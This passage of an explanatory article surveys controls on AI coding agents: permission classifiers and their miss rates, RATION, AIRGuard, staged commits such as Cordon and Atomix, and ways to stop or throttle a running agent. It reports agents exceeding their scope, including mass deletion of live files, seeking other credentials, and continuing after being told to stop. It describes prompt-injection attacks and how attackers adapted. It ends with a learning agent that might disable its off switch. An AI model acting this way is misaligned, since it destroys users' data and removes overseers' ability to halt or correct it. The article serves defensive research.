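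Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60% of unrequested actions when each action needed their approval. Yan's participants had just practiced judging examples, and they saw only 18 actions, more than a third of which deserved refusal. Someone who sees one dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones has much less reason to expect it. Approval prompts may therefore work reasonably well when they are rare and often warranted, but most coding agents don't use them that way.

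Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 on how much harm each contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. They can't show which mode does more harm overall. Suppose the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented figures). Flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been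 doing riskier work.

Anthropic hired two outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include some attacks that Anthropic had never received. Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without the classifier, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to attack, and Auto-review made a larger difference, reducing the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

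### Why the miss rates differ

An 89% catch rate means the classifier missed 11%. Other tests of auto mode produced very different figures. In the table, a miss is a bad action that the gate allowed, and a false alarm is an acceptable action that it blocked.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the first independent test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same 128 tasks with newer software.

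| Test of auto mode | Bad actions tested | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions beyond the intended scope of 128 ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 31.9% of acceptable calls that reached the classifier |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not part of the comparison |
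| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 actions beyond the intended scope of the same 128 requests | 54% | 37% |

The March figure comes from actions that Anthropic employees had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards. There were only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

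Ji and colleagues designed every case so that it was hard to tell what the user had consented to. Each request had a clear goal but left open exactly what the agent could change or how risky the change could be. They counted all 253 actions that changed something, including the 36.8% that never reached the classifier because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review. When an expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier missed 70.3% of the bad actions among the 160 it did judge.

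Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the difference in workload and don't regard the results as contradictory. That is fair, but the benchmark's workload isn't unusual. Its tasks include cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and Anthropic uses very similar incidents to illustrate what auto mode should block.

Yang and colleagues found a more specific explanation, which is that the rule an action broke was usually missing from both the user's request and the earlier tool results. This was true of 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, of which the gates in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93%. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't state this limit. The agent proposed deleting someone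 else's files, and the gate approved.

A careful person with the same information could have made the same mistake, although asking the user would have been better. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, the gates missed 8% to 26% of the same actions. They also blocked fewer acceptable ones, and Claude Code's false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents started with the rule, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 complete reruns. However, the added rules came straight from the answer key, and real users will rarely describe the limits so completely.

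Neither stronger models nor more information reliably made up for a missing rule. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to give a final judgment on any call that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Once the rule was explicit, more information helped. In a common test with several models, the gates missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they received only the commands, and 4% when they also received earlier tool results. A cancellation command contains only the job's number, so withholding tool results to protect the classifier from planted text also hides the job owner's name.

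Even when given the rule, Codex's reviewer also approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated as both poorly authorized and medium risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its written reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Deleting a colleague's file is less serious if the file can be restored, but the agent still needs permission to delete it.

### Harmful sequences of acceptable calls

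An agent's job may include reading a salary table and emailing a consultant. If the agent sends the email after reading the table, it may leak the salaries. A gate that checks only the email's recipient would let the email through.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes "policies on paths". Each policy is a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) that returns the probability that an agent's next action would break the policy. A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has already taken, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all of the organization's agents. The shared record matters when one agent has read confidential data and another is about to send a message. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of action.

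The gate combines the scores with the formula v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which gives the chance that the action breaks at least one policy if the risks are independent. Suppose the salary table has a sensitivity of 4 out of 5. One policy scores any outside message by the most sensitive data the agent has read, so it gives the email 4/5 = 0.8. Another divides the number of steps taken by a maximum of 100, so it gives 0.1 after ten steps. The combined score for the email is v = 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.1) = 0.82, and the gate might block it or ask a person. If the agent had sent the same email at the same step without reading the table, v would be 0.1.

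This design catches the leak but also gives high scores to harmless actions. After the agent has read the salary table, an email to the consultant about lunch gets the same 0.82. Small scores also accumulate, so 20 policies at 0.05 each produce a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody yet has the data to turn such scores into real probabilities. Their paper contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a gate of this kind.

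RATION, a system from the AI company Perplexity, limits quantities that build up during a run. In an example from *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a planted log entry makes an agent keep restarting a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

Before a task starts, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email, how much money one transfer may move, or how many messages may be sent. It also matches the request to a category of past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within.

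During the run, ordinary software checks every call and updates the totals. It blocks a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold based on past runs, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. For example, if the threshold is eight changes, the ninth triggers a pause and the threshold rises to 12. Further pauses raise it to 18 and then 27. A persistent agent can therefore get past these thresholds, but the user's stated limits on totals stay fixed.

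On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced successful prompt injections from 38.7% to 16.5%. Agents also completed slightly more of their tasks under attack, 69.1% instead of 65.7%. On the other three benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Du and colleagues then added the controls one at a time on two sets of tasks:

| Controls in place | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded, DTap telecom tasks |
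|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| User's limits on single calls | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Most of the protection came from limits on single calls. Limits on totals also helped a lot on AgentDyn, but the thresholds from past runs made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. Attackers who adapted to RATION raised their success rate on those tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mainly by altering tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the two strongest attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time.

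### AIRGuard and the cost in usefulness

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on authority with a record of the run. It is based on the principle that "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." For instance, a web page may mention an email address, but only the user or a trusted policy can authorize an email to it. For each call, AIRGuard identifies what the call would do, its target, and which document prompted it. It then checks whether the task's authority covers the call, estimates the risk if the call is sensitive, and looks for dangerous sequences such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server. Besides allowing or blocking the call, it can ask the user, inspect a script or run it in a sandbox.

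Qin and colleagues tested it on AgentTrap, which has 91 attacks and 50 ordinary tasks, and on DTAP-150, which has 100 malicious tasks and 50 ordinary ones. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AIRGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
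| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |

AIRGuard had little downside on AgentTrap. On DTAP-150, it stopped six more of every 100 attacks against Sonnet, but the agent also failed 18 more of every 100 ordinary tasks. Few companies would accept that tradeoff unless attacks were common or very expensive.

One AgentTrap case suggests why AIRGuard can interfere with ordinary tasks. A helper script for editing presentations also inserted a hidden note. AIRGuard stopped the attack because the task allowed the agent to read and write files but not to run scripts. The agent then reported that it couldn't do the task.

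Qin and colleagues also tried putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it, the same kind of control as the PocketOS rules file. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, but it lowered the rate of successful attacks only from 22% to 17%.

### When a check is worth making

Let p be the chance that a call is seriously wrong, c the chance that the check catches the error, L the loss that nobody can recover afterwards, and k the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − c) × L, plus the cost k. The check is worth making if the second total is smaller, which simplifies to:

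p × c × L > k

Suppose one call in 1,000 is seriously wrong and each such error causes an unrecoverable loss of $100,000 (both figures are invented). The expected loss is then $100 per call. A person who catches 13.6% of errors saves an average of $13.60 per check, and a classifier that catches 89% saves $89. These catch rates come from Anthropic's August study and would be lower for ambiguous requests like those in Ji and colleagues' test.

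In this example, a person's review is worth doing if it costs $1 in time. But agents make many calls that are far less likely to be wrong. At one serious error in 100,000 calls, the same review saves about 14 cents, less than the $1 it costs. A classifier saves 89 cents, which should easily cover its running cost.

k should include the cost of false alarms. If each one wastes $5 of someone's time, a false alarm rate of 0.4% adds two cents to every check, while a rate of 37% adds $1.85. At an error rate of one in 100,000, only the classifier with the lower false alarm rate is worth running.

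A backup makes review less valuable by reducing L. If a tested copy cuts the unrecoverable loss from $100,000 to $500, a person's review saves only about seven cents, even at one error in 1,000. Asking less often may also raise c for the prompts that remain, if people refuse more readily when they have seen fewer of them. Sending a person every call therefore takes up their time and also makes them less likely to notice a harmful one.

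A second check is useful only if it catches dangerous actions that the first one missed. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of them. In the $100,000 example, adding a tester's approval to every call that the classifier allowed would have saved about 57 cents per call, less than the $1 each review costs.

It makes more sense to reserve human review for calls where L is large and the reviewer knows something that the classifier doesn't. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar division at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Engineers there use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, and let the classifier judge the rest. One of them switches back to manual approval when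 Claude reviews another person's code, and reads each review before it goes out.

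## Holding effects back until the task is checked

Staging holds back an agent's effects until the whole task has been checked. The agent works on a copy of the files or data, and its emails and payments wait in a queue, so nothing becomes lasting or visible to others before the check. If the check fails, the harness discards the copy and everything in the queue. A gate that checks one call at a time, by contrast, has to allow or block each call before anyone knows what the agent will do next.

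The idea comes from databases. Moving $100 between two bank accounts takes two changes, and if the computer crashes between them, the money has left one account without reaching the other. Programmers prevent this by grouping the changes into a transaction. Either both changes take effect or neither does (atomicity), and the result must obey the database's rules, such as no negative balances (consistency). Simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other (isolation), and a crash can't erase a committed transaction (durability).

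*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies these four properties to agents, so that an agent's effects become visible only after the required steps and checks have succeeded. The properties fit agents imperfectly. A bank transfer takes milliseconds, touches one database and does the same thing every time, whereas an agent may work for hours across files, databases and other companies' services, and may do a failed task differently if the harness restarts it.

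### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that stages an agent's work at the point where the harness would normally run its tool calls. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log, summarizes it, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the on-call team's Slack channel. The log contains an API key. A gate would probably allow each call, since reading logs is necessary, summarizing them is routine and the team expects a message, but together the calls may put the key in the Slack channel.

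Cordon handles the task in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but its file changes go into a separate copy and its Slack message goes into an outbox. When the agent reads a file again, it gets the edited copy. Cordon also records which results, edits and messages drew on which earlier results, in this case log → summary → Slack message.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the whole record at once. One rule is that no chain may lead from a secret to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it.
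3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes to the real folder and releases the message. If not, it discards the changes, cancels the message and keeps a record of what happened.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the task, E is its outward effects, and W and D are its local writes and deletions. Cₜ combines what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what policy allows, all at time t. A task may commit only if it satisfies those constraints, its outward effects are still being held back, and Cordon can still undo its local changes. The time matters because a user may withdraw permission while the agent is working.

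A filter that searched the Slack message for the key could miss it if the agent had encoded it. Cordon follows the chain back to the log, so rewording doesn't hide the connection. But Cordon may also hold up a harmless message that summarizes the log without the key, because that message still comes from the secret log. The method also works only if something has already marked the log as secret.

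Staging can also reveal effects that aren't clear from a command's wording. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added data to the computer's remote login settings. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Both commands had changed only the copy, so Cordon could inspect the results and discard them.

### How well Cordon worked

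Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45. Stand-ins for the existing defenses stopped 14 of the violations, detected five only after they happened and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

This shows that Cordon works as designed, but gives little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere. The same team wrote the workflows, the adapters and Cordon itself, and Cordon's rules address all five risks. The researchers report no tests against attacks designed to get around it. They also tested each workflow with only one adapter, so several existing defenses combined might have stopped more than 14. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in one commercial harness.

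Cordon didn't always refuse the violations it stopped. In timing runs on the same 45 workflows, it requested approval 36 to 45 times, depending on how the researchers answered. A person may therefore still have to make the final decision, which risks approval fatigue.

Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on ordinary tasks: its score rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on one benchmark and stayed at 100% on another. These scores don't measure how often Cordon interrupted someone over a harmless action.

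In 15 trials on local files, Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, compared with 11 to 22 milliseconds for three methods using Git. The agent could continue its task after all 15 of Cordon's rollbacks. With the most thorough Git method it could continue after 12, and with the other two it never could. However, Cordon does more work in advance. The failed step, the rollback and a test that work could continue together took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git. The 4.17 milliseconds also covers only discarding staged changes, so it doesn't apply to messages already sent.

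### Simpler ways to hold work back

Staging systems simpler than Cordon can provide most of the benefit, but they hold back fewer effects, and each leaves a different gap.

| Form | What waits | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The whole action, until someone accepts a plan or list of changes | Effects that the preview didn't predict |
| Code branch | Changes to the project's main version | Calls to live services while the agent tests its code |
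| Database branch | Changes to the main copy of the data | Emails and payments |
| Sandbox | Changes to files outside it | Anything sent over a permitted network connection |
| Delay | A message, payment or deletion | The same action, once the time runs out |

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent combines previews with code branches. The agent can write a plan and change the code on a separate branch, and the user can review the differences before proposing them for the main version. According to GitHub, the agent can upload changes to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own work. If a project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the user who asked for the change, so someone else has to approve it.

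Code suits this arrangement because Git already keeps versions, separates branches and merges them. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, point out that most other fields have nothing similar. When an agent reschedules a delivery, for example, others may see the change immediately.

Databases are starting to support branches, which are separate versions that people can change without affecting the original. Branches save space by sharing unchanged data. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding loyalty tiers to a customer table. The agent adds an empty column in one branch, then creates a second branch from it to fill the column in. Tests show that nearly every customer has ended up in the lowest tier. The agent goes back to the branch with the empty column, starts a third branch with new thresholds, and merges that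 one when the tests pass, so the wrong tiers never reach the live data.

Agents already use such branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* reports that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. Current products handle this use poorly. Ang and colleagues found that Neon added almost no delay to ordinary work on the data, but took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. In *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), none of the five systems tested completed the benchmark, and many took seconds or minutes to create a branch.

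These results matter less for staging than for the agents in the benchmarks that explore hundreds or thousands of alternatives. Checking one task before it commits may take only a branch or two, and waiting a few seconds for each is tolerable. A bigger obstacle is that only some of these databases can merge a branch back into the original.

BranchFS, which Wang and Zheng (2026) present in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, creates a branch of an agent's files in under 350 microseconds and copies a file only when the agent first changes it. An agent can try several repairs in parallel and keep the first that passes its tests. *TClone* (2026) copies a whole running desktop, including open programs. The system can't reverse an email sent or an online payment made from the copy, so the paper recommends restricting the copy's network access, delaying outward actions or requiring approval for them.

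The simplest way to hold back an effect is to delay it, as Railway does by waiting 48 hours before a deletion. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a trade within a cancellation window as partially reversible but a message to a customer as hard to reverse. Holding the message for ten minutes would help only if someone noticed the mistake in that time. An agent working overnight would need a much longer delay or an automatic check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that undoing a change to a local file doesn't withdraw a version that has already been released, so the delay also has to cover the effect that matters.

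### Releasing messages when the task succeeds

The queue in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) releases messages when the task is ready to commit, not after a fixed time. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately, because the agent needs the providers' answers and can cancel later. It holds the email and reports the message to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations, though the hotel may still charge a cancellation fee.

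Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 500 emails that should not be sent because, for example, a tool had failed or the agent was working from outdated information. Atomix released none of them, while a system that only tried to compensate afterwards released 400. In a companion test, Atomix delivered all 500 valid emails.

Atomix depends on someone labeling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent. A queue also can't guarantee that either all of its messages go through or none do. If an agent queues two payments and the second fails after the first has gone through, the task is left half finished. Preventing that would require cooperation from the services that receive the payments.

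### Where staging breaks

Staging works badly when the agent needs a real reply to continue. If an email is the last step, the harness can tell the agent that it is queued. But if the email asks a customer which date suits them, the agent can't do anything useful until the customer answers. The harness could split the task in two and check the first half before sending the question, but it would then have to approve the email without knowing what the agent will do with the answer.

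*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's software. An agent fixing a fault has to apply a change and observe what happens. Nobody can make a meaningful copy of the running cluster, and the agent can't tell whether a change works while it waits in a queue. CoAgent therefore saves what it needs to undo such a change, then applies it immediately instead of staging it.

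Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services accept an agent's changes provisionally and make them final only when the agent's software confirms them. An airline might hold a seat and return a real booking reference, then release the seat if no confirmation arrives. The service would have to decide how long to wait, since some agents work for hours and nobody else can buy a seat while it is held.

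A copy may also differ from the original. *ClawsBench* (2026) uses imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services to test office agents safely. Comparing them with the real services exposed 11 recurring types of bug and 65 quirks that the imitations had to reproduce. An agent that succeeds against a less careful imitation may fail when its changes reach the real service.

Even a perfect copy goes out of date once the original changes. BranchFS avoids this by making the original read-only while branches exist and invalidating the other branches as soon as one commits. That's reasonable for a folder that only one agent uses, but a shop can't stop taking orders while an agent cleans up its customer database.

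If the original stays open, other people and agents can change the same data. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 sets of code changes by agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with the project's main version. They excluded changes that projects had already merged, so the rate for all agents' work is probably lower. Changes with a typical size of two lines conflicted in about 10% of cases, compared with nearly 30% for 25 lines, which is a good reason to stage work in small pieces.

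Agents' changes also conflict with each other. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, merged pairs of changes that had been open at the same time. The pairs conflicted 19.8% of the time when the same kind of agent had written both changes, and 41.7% of the time when different kinds had. Git finds such conflicts by comparing text, so these figures leave out changes that merge cleanly but don't work together.

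Lyu and colleagues recorded a conflict of that second sort on a live cluster. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software. Another was preparing a trial copy of one of those services. The events happened in this order:

1. The repair agent listed the services that needed fixing.
2. The other agent read which version the service was running and created a trial copy with the same, faulty version.
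3. The repair agent fixed every service on its list, which didn't include the new copy.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy ended up with the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version. The agents never changed the same item, so comparing their changes would reveal no conflict.

To catch this, the final check has to confirm that everything the agent read is still true. This check can fail often because agents read so much. If an agent reads 200 records and each has a 0.1% chance of changing before the task ends (invented figures), the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Most such changes won't matter to the task, but a strict check would still make the agent start again. On ten sets of tasks with conflicts, Lyu and colleagues found that restarting was slower than running the agents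 one at a time and used 1.83 times as much text. CoAgent instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, but it relies on the model to identify which changes matter.

The final check can also be wrong. For code, it is often a set of automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed changes written by AI models. After an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would have accepted only about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often current agents write harmful code. The human check was also unreliable,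 as the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

Tests can even pass because of a mistake. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, two agents edit the same test file and one version silently replaces the other. The tests still pass, but part of what they should cover never runs.

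## Stopping or redirecting a running agent

Gates and staging act before an action takes effect. When harmful actions get past them, someone can still pause the agent, end the run, withdraw its credentials or change its instructions. None of these measures reverses what has already happened, and each leaves something running or unfinished. Some agents start other agents, called helpers, that each do part of the job.

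| Intervention | Calls already sent | Helper agents | Half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Usually finish, and the harness holds the results | Carry on unless the harness pauses them too | Waits, and may be out of date when the agent resumes |
| End the run | Local commands stop only if the harness kills their processes; outside services carry on | Carry on unless the harness ends them too | Stays half done, with no agent to finish it |
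| Withdraw credentials | Requests that the service has accepted usually finish; later ones fail | Lose access only if they use the same credentials | Stays half done, and the agent can't clean up |
| Change instructions | Usually finish | Follow their old instructions until they receive new ones | The agent has to work out what still fits |

### Pausing and ending a run

During a pause, the harness starts no new calls but keeps the conversation and the queue of pending actions. An approval prompt is a short pause. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, sets a strict standard for obeying a pause. The agent may inspect the state of the work, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report its status and ask whether to resume. It fails if it runs something from the queue, publishes a result or resumes without clearance, even if it has acknowledged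 the pause.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends checking for a stop request before every tool call and every model call. To end a run completely, the harness also has to withdraw open approval prompts, so that a late click on "Allow" does nothing, and kill every process that the agent's commands have started.

Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom and tested it by pressing Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. In all three runs, Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion" and made no new requests to the model, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. Killing the whole harness instead stopped the command, also in all three runs. This was a small test of one private product, but the same fault would be easy to miss elsewhere because the screen shows the command as stopped.

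The harness in *Agentao* (2026) passes a cancellation signal only to tools that support one. Many outside services don't support cancellation, so closing Cursor wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS deletion once Railway had received the command.

If the user resumes the conversation, the model needs an accurate account of what the stop did. Otherwise it may repeat a payment that went through or rely on a file it never finished writing. Joshi recommends different messages for a call that never ran, a call that didn't finish and a call whose outcome is unknown. *Agentao* handles cancelled calls like denied ones, with a message instructing the model not to try the denied action another way. That instruction makes sense after a refusal, but Joshi counts it as an error after a stop because nobody refused the call.

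Munirathinam (2026) found in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* that agents often carry on when asked to stop, so a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Withdrawing credentials

Withdrawing an agent's credentials takes effect at the service, so it works wherever the agent is running and even if the harness isn't responding. Munirathinam lists it, along with killing the process and cutting the network connection, as a last resort for agents outside the operator's control. It would also limit a command that kept running after a stop, as in Crewroom, if the command needed the credential for its next request.

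Revoking an agent's access token doesn't always take effect immediately, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. Revocation can also break other software that uses the same token. If the run is still going, the agent may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. It's therefore safer to end the run as well, and to keep a separate credential for whoever has to clean up.

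### How much damage a delay allows

If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the damage before a stop is

damage = rate of harmful actions × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026) describes a Reddit post, which has since disappeared, in which a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to repair software that analyzes stock options, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files.

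The agent didn't recognize the junctions and followed them while cleaning up. It deleted about 55,550 files but was supposed to delete only about 7,300. It also destroyed the file contents that Git had stored, so the files couldn't be restored from the project's history. The agent told the developer only after it had finished. All of this coverage comes from one developer's account, but the calculation depends only on the number of files and the time.

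The agent deleted live files at an average of 468 a second. If it worked at a constant speed, this is what a stop would have saved:

| Total delay | Live files lost | Live files saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 468 | 47,750 |
| 10 seconds | 4,681 | 43,537 |
| 60 seconds | 28,088 | 20,130 |
| 103 seconds | 48,218 | 0 |

Ten seconds is a fast reaction, because the developer would have to be watching, realize that the files were live, and find the right key. Even then, a stop like Crewroom's would have saved nothing if it had left the deletion running.

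Slow mistakes can also do a lot of damage if nobody notices them. An agent that sends one wrong invoice every two minutes will have sent 300 after ten hours overnight. An alert after the first few invoices would let someone stop the agent early, whereas a quicker way to halt it would make little difference.

### Rate limits and automatic stops

When people can't react faster, a harness can slow the agent down. If people are willing to lose at most L files and a stop takes T seconds, the agent should delete no more than L/T files a second. With a maximum loss of 100 files and a stop that takes ten seconds, the limit would be ten files a second. At that rate, the 7,300 deletions the developer wanted would have taken about 12 minutes, which is acceptable for a background job.

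The limit has to count files rather than tool calls, though. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletions to a cleanup script that the agent had written. A harness can run a whole script in one call, so the agent might never have reached a threshold on calls like those in RATION. The limit would have to be in the sandbox, the file system or the service that carries out the deletions.

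A check between tool calls would be too late for the same reason. Munirathinam tested software that scans every tool result for a halt notice and ends the loop when it finds one. It ended all 120 runs that contained a notice and none of the 60 that didn't. As Munirathinam acknowledges, this follows almost directly from the design. But the software can act only when a tool returns a result, and a script that takes 103 seconds may delete everything before it returns one.

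An automatic stop can also trigger when a total is reached. Suppose the file system had allowed 7,500 deletions, slightly more than the job needed, and had taken a tenth of a second to start blocking further ones. At the rate above, roughly 50 more files would have been deleted. Even if all the deleted files had been live, more than 40,000 live files would have survived. A ban on deleting anything outside the test folder would have protected more, but only if it checked where each junction led, because the live files' paths would have made them appear to be inside the folder.

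Automatic stops also interrupt legitimate work, so it makes sense for them to pause the agent and block further changes until a person can check for a false alarm and let it continue. Rate limits don't help when a single call does all the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion.

### How often people interrupt agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

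In Anthropic's study of Claude, new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more correction. The study doesn't report how many interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

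Most interruptions weren't emergencies. In 32% of them, users were adding technical context or correcting something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on complex tasks. A question before a risky action is better than a fast interruption because it comes before any damage, but an agent asks only if it recognizes that it is unsure.

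The study also covered 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified each call separately, using the instructions and conversation up to that point, so it couldn't follow a whole session or see what happened afterwards. It sometimes couldn't tell a real action from a test.

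Anthropic's researchers checked samples by hand and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. Human involvement also doesn't mean that anyone could have stopped the call, and it was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of calls, not tasks, so an agent that makes 300 calls at that rate will make 2.4 irreversible ones on average.

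These figures come from before auto mode was the default, and people may now interrupt more or less often. Joshi has a newer but tiny sample, the logs of about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom. The person stopped 40 turns, or one in nine, and the other 320 were completed.

### Why a learning agent might avoid interruption

Some agents learn from rewards while they work, and interruptions can distort what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Suppose it earns 0.6 points for sorting and 1 point for fetching (invented figures). It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone interrupts it and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside then earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner only wanted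 to keep it out of the rain. If the robot could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

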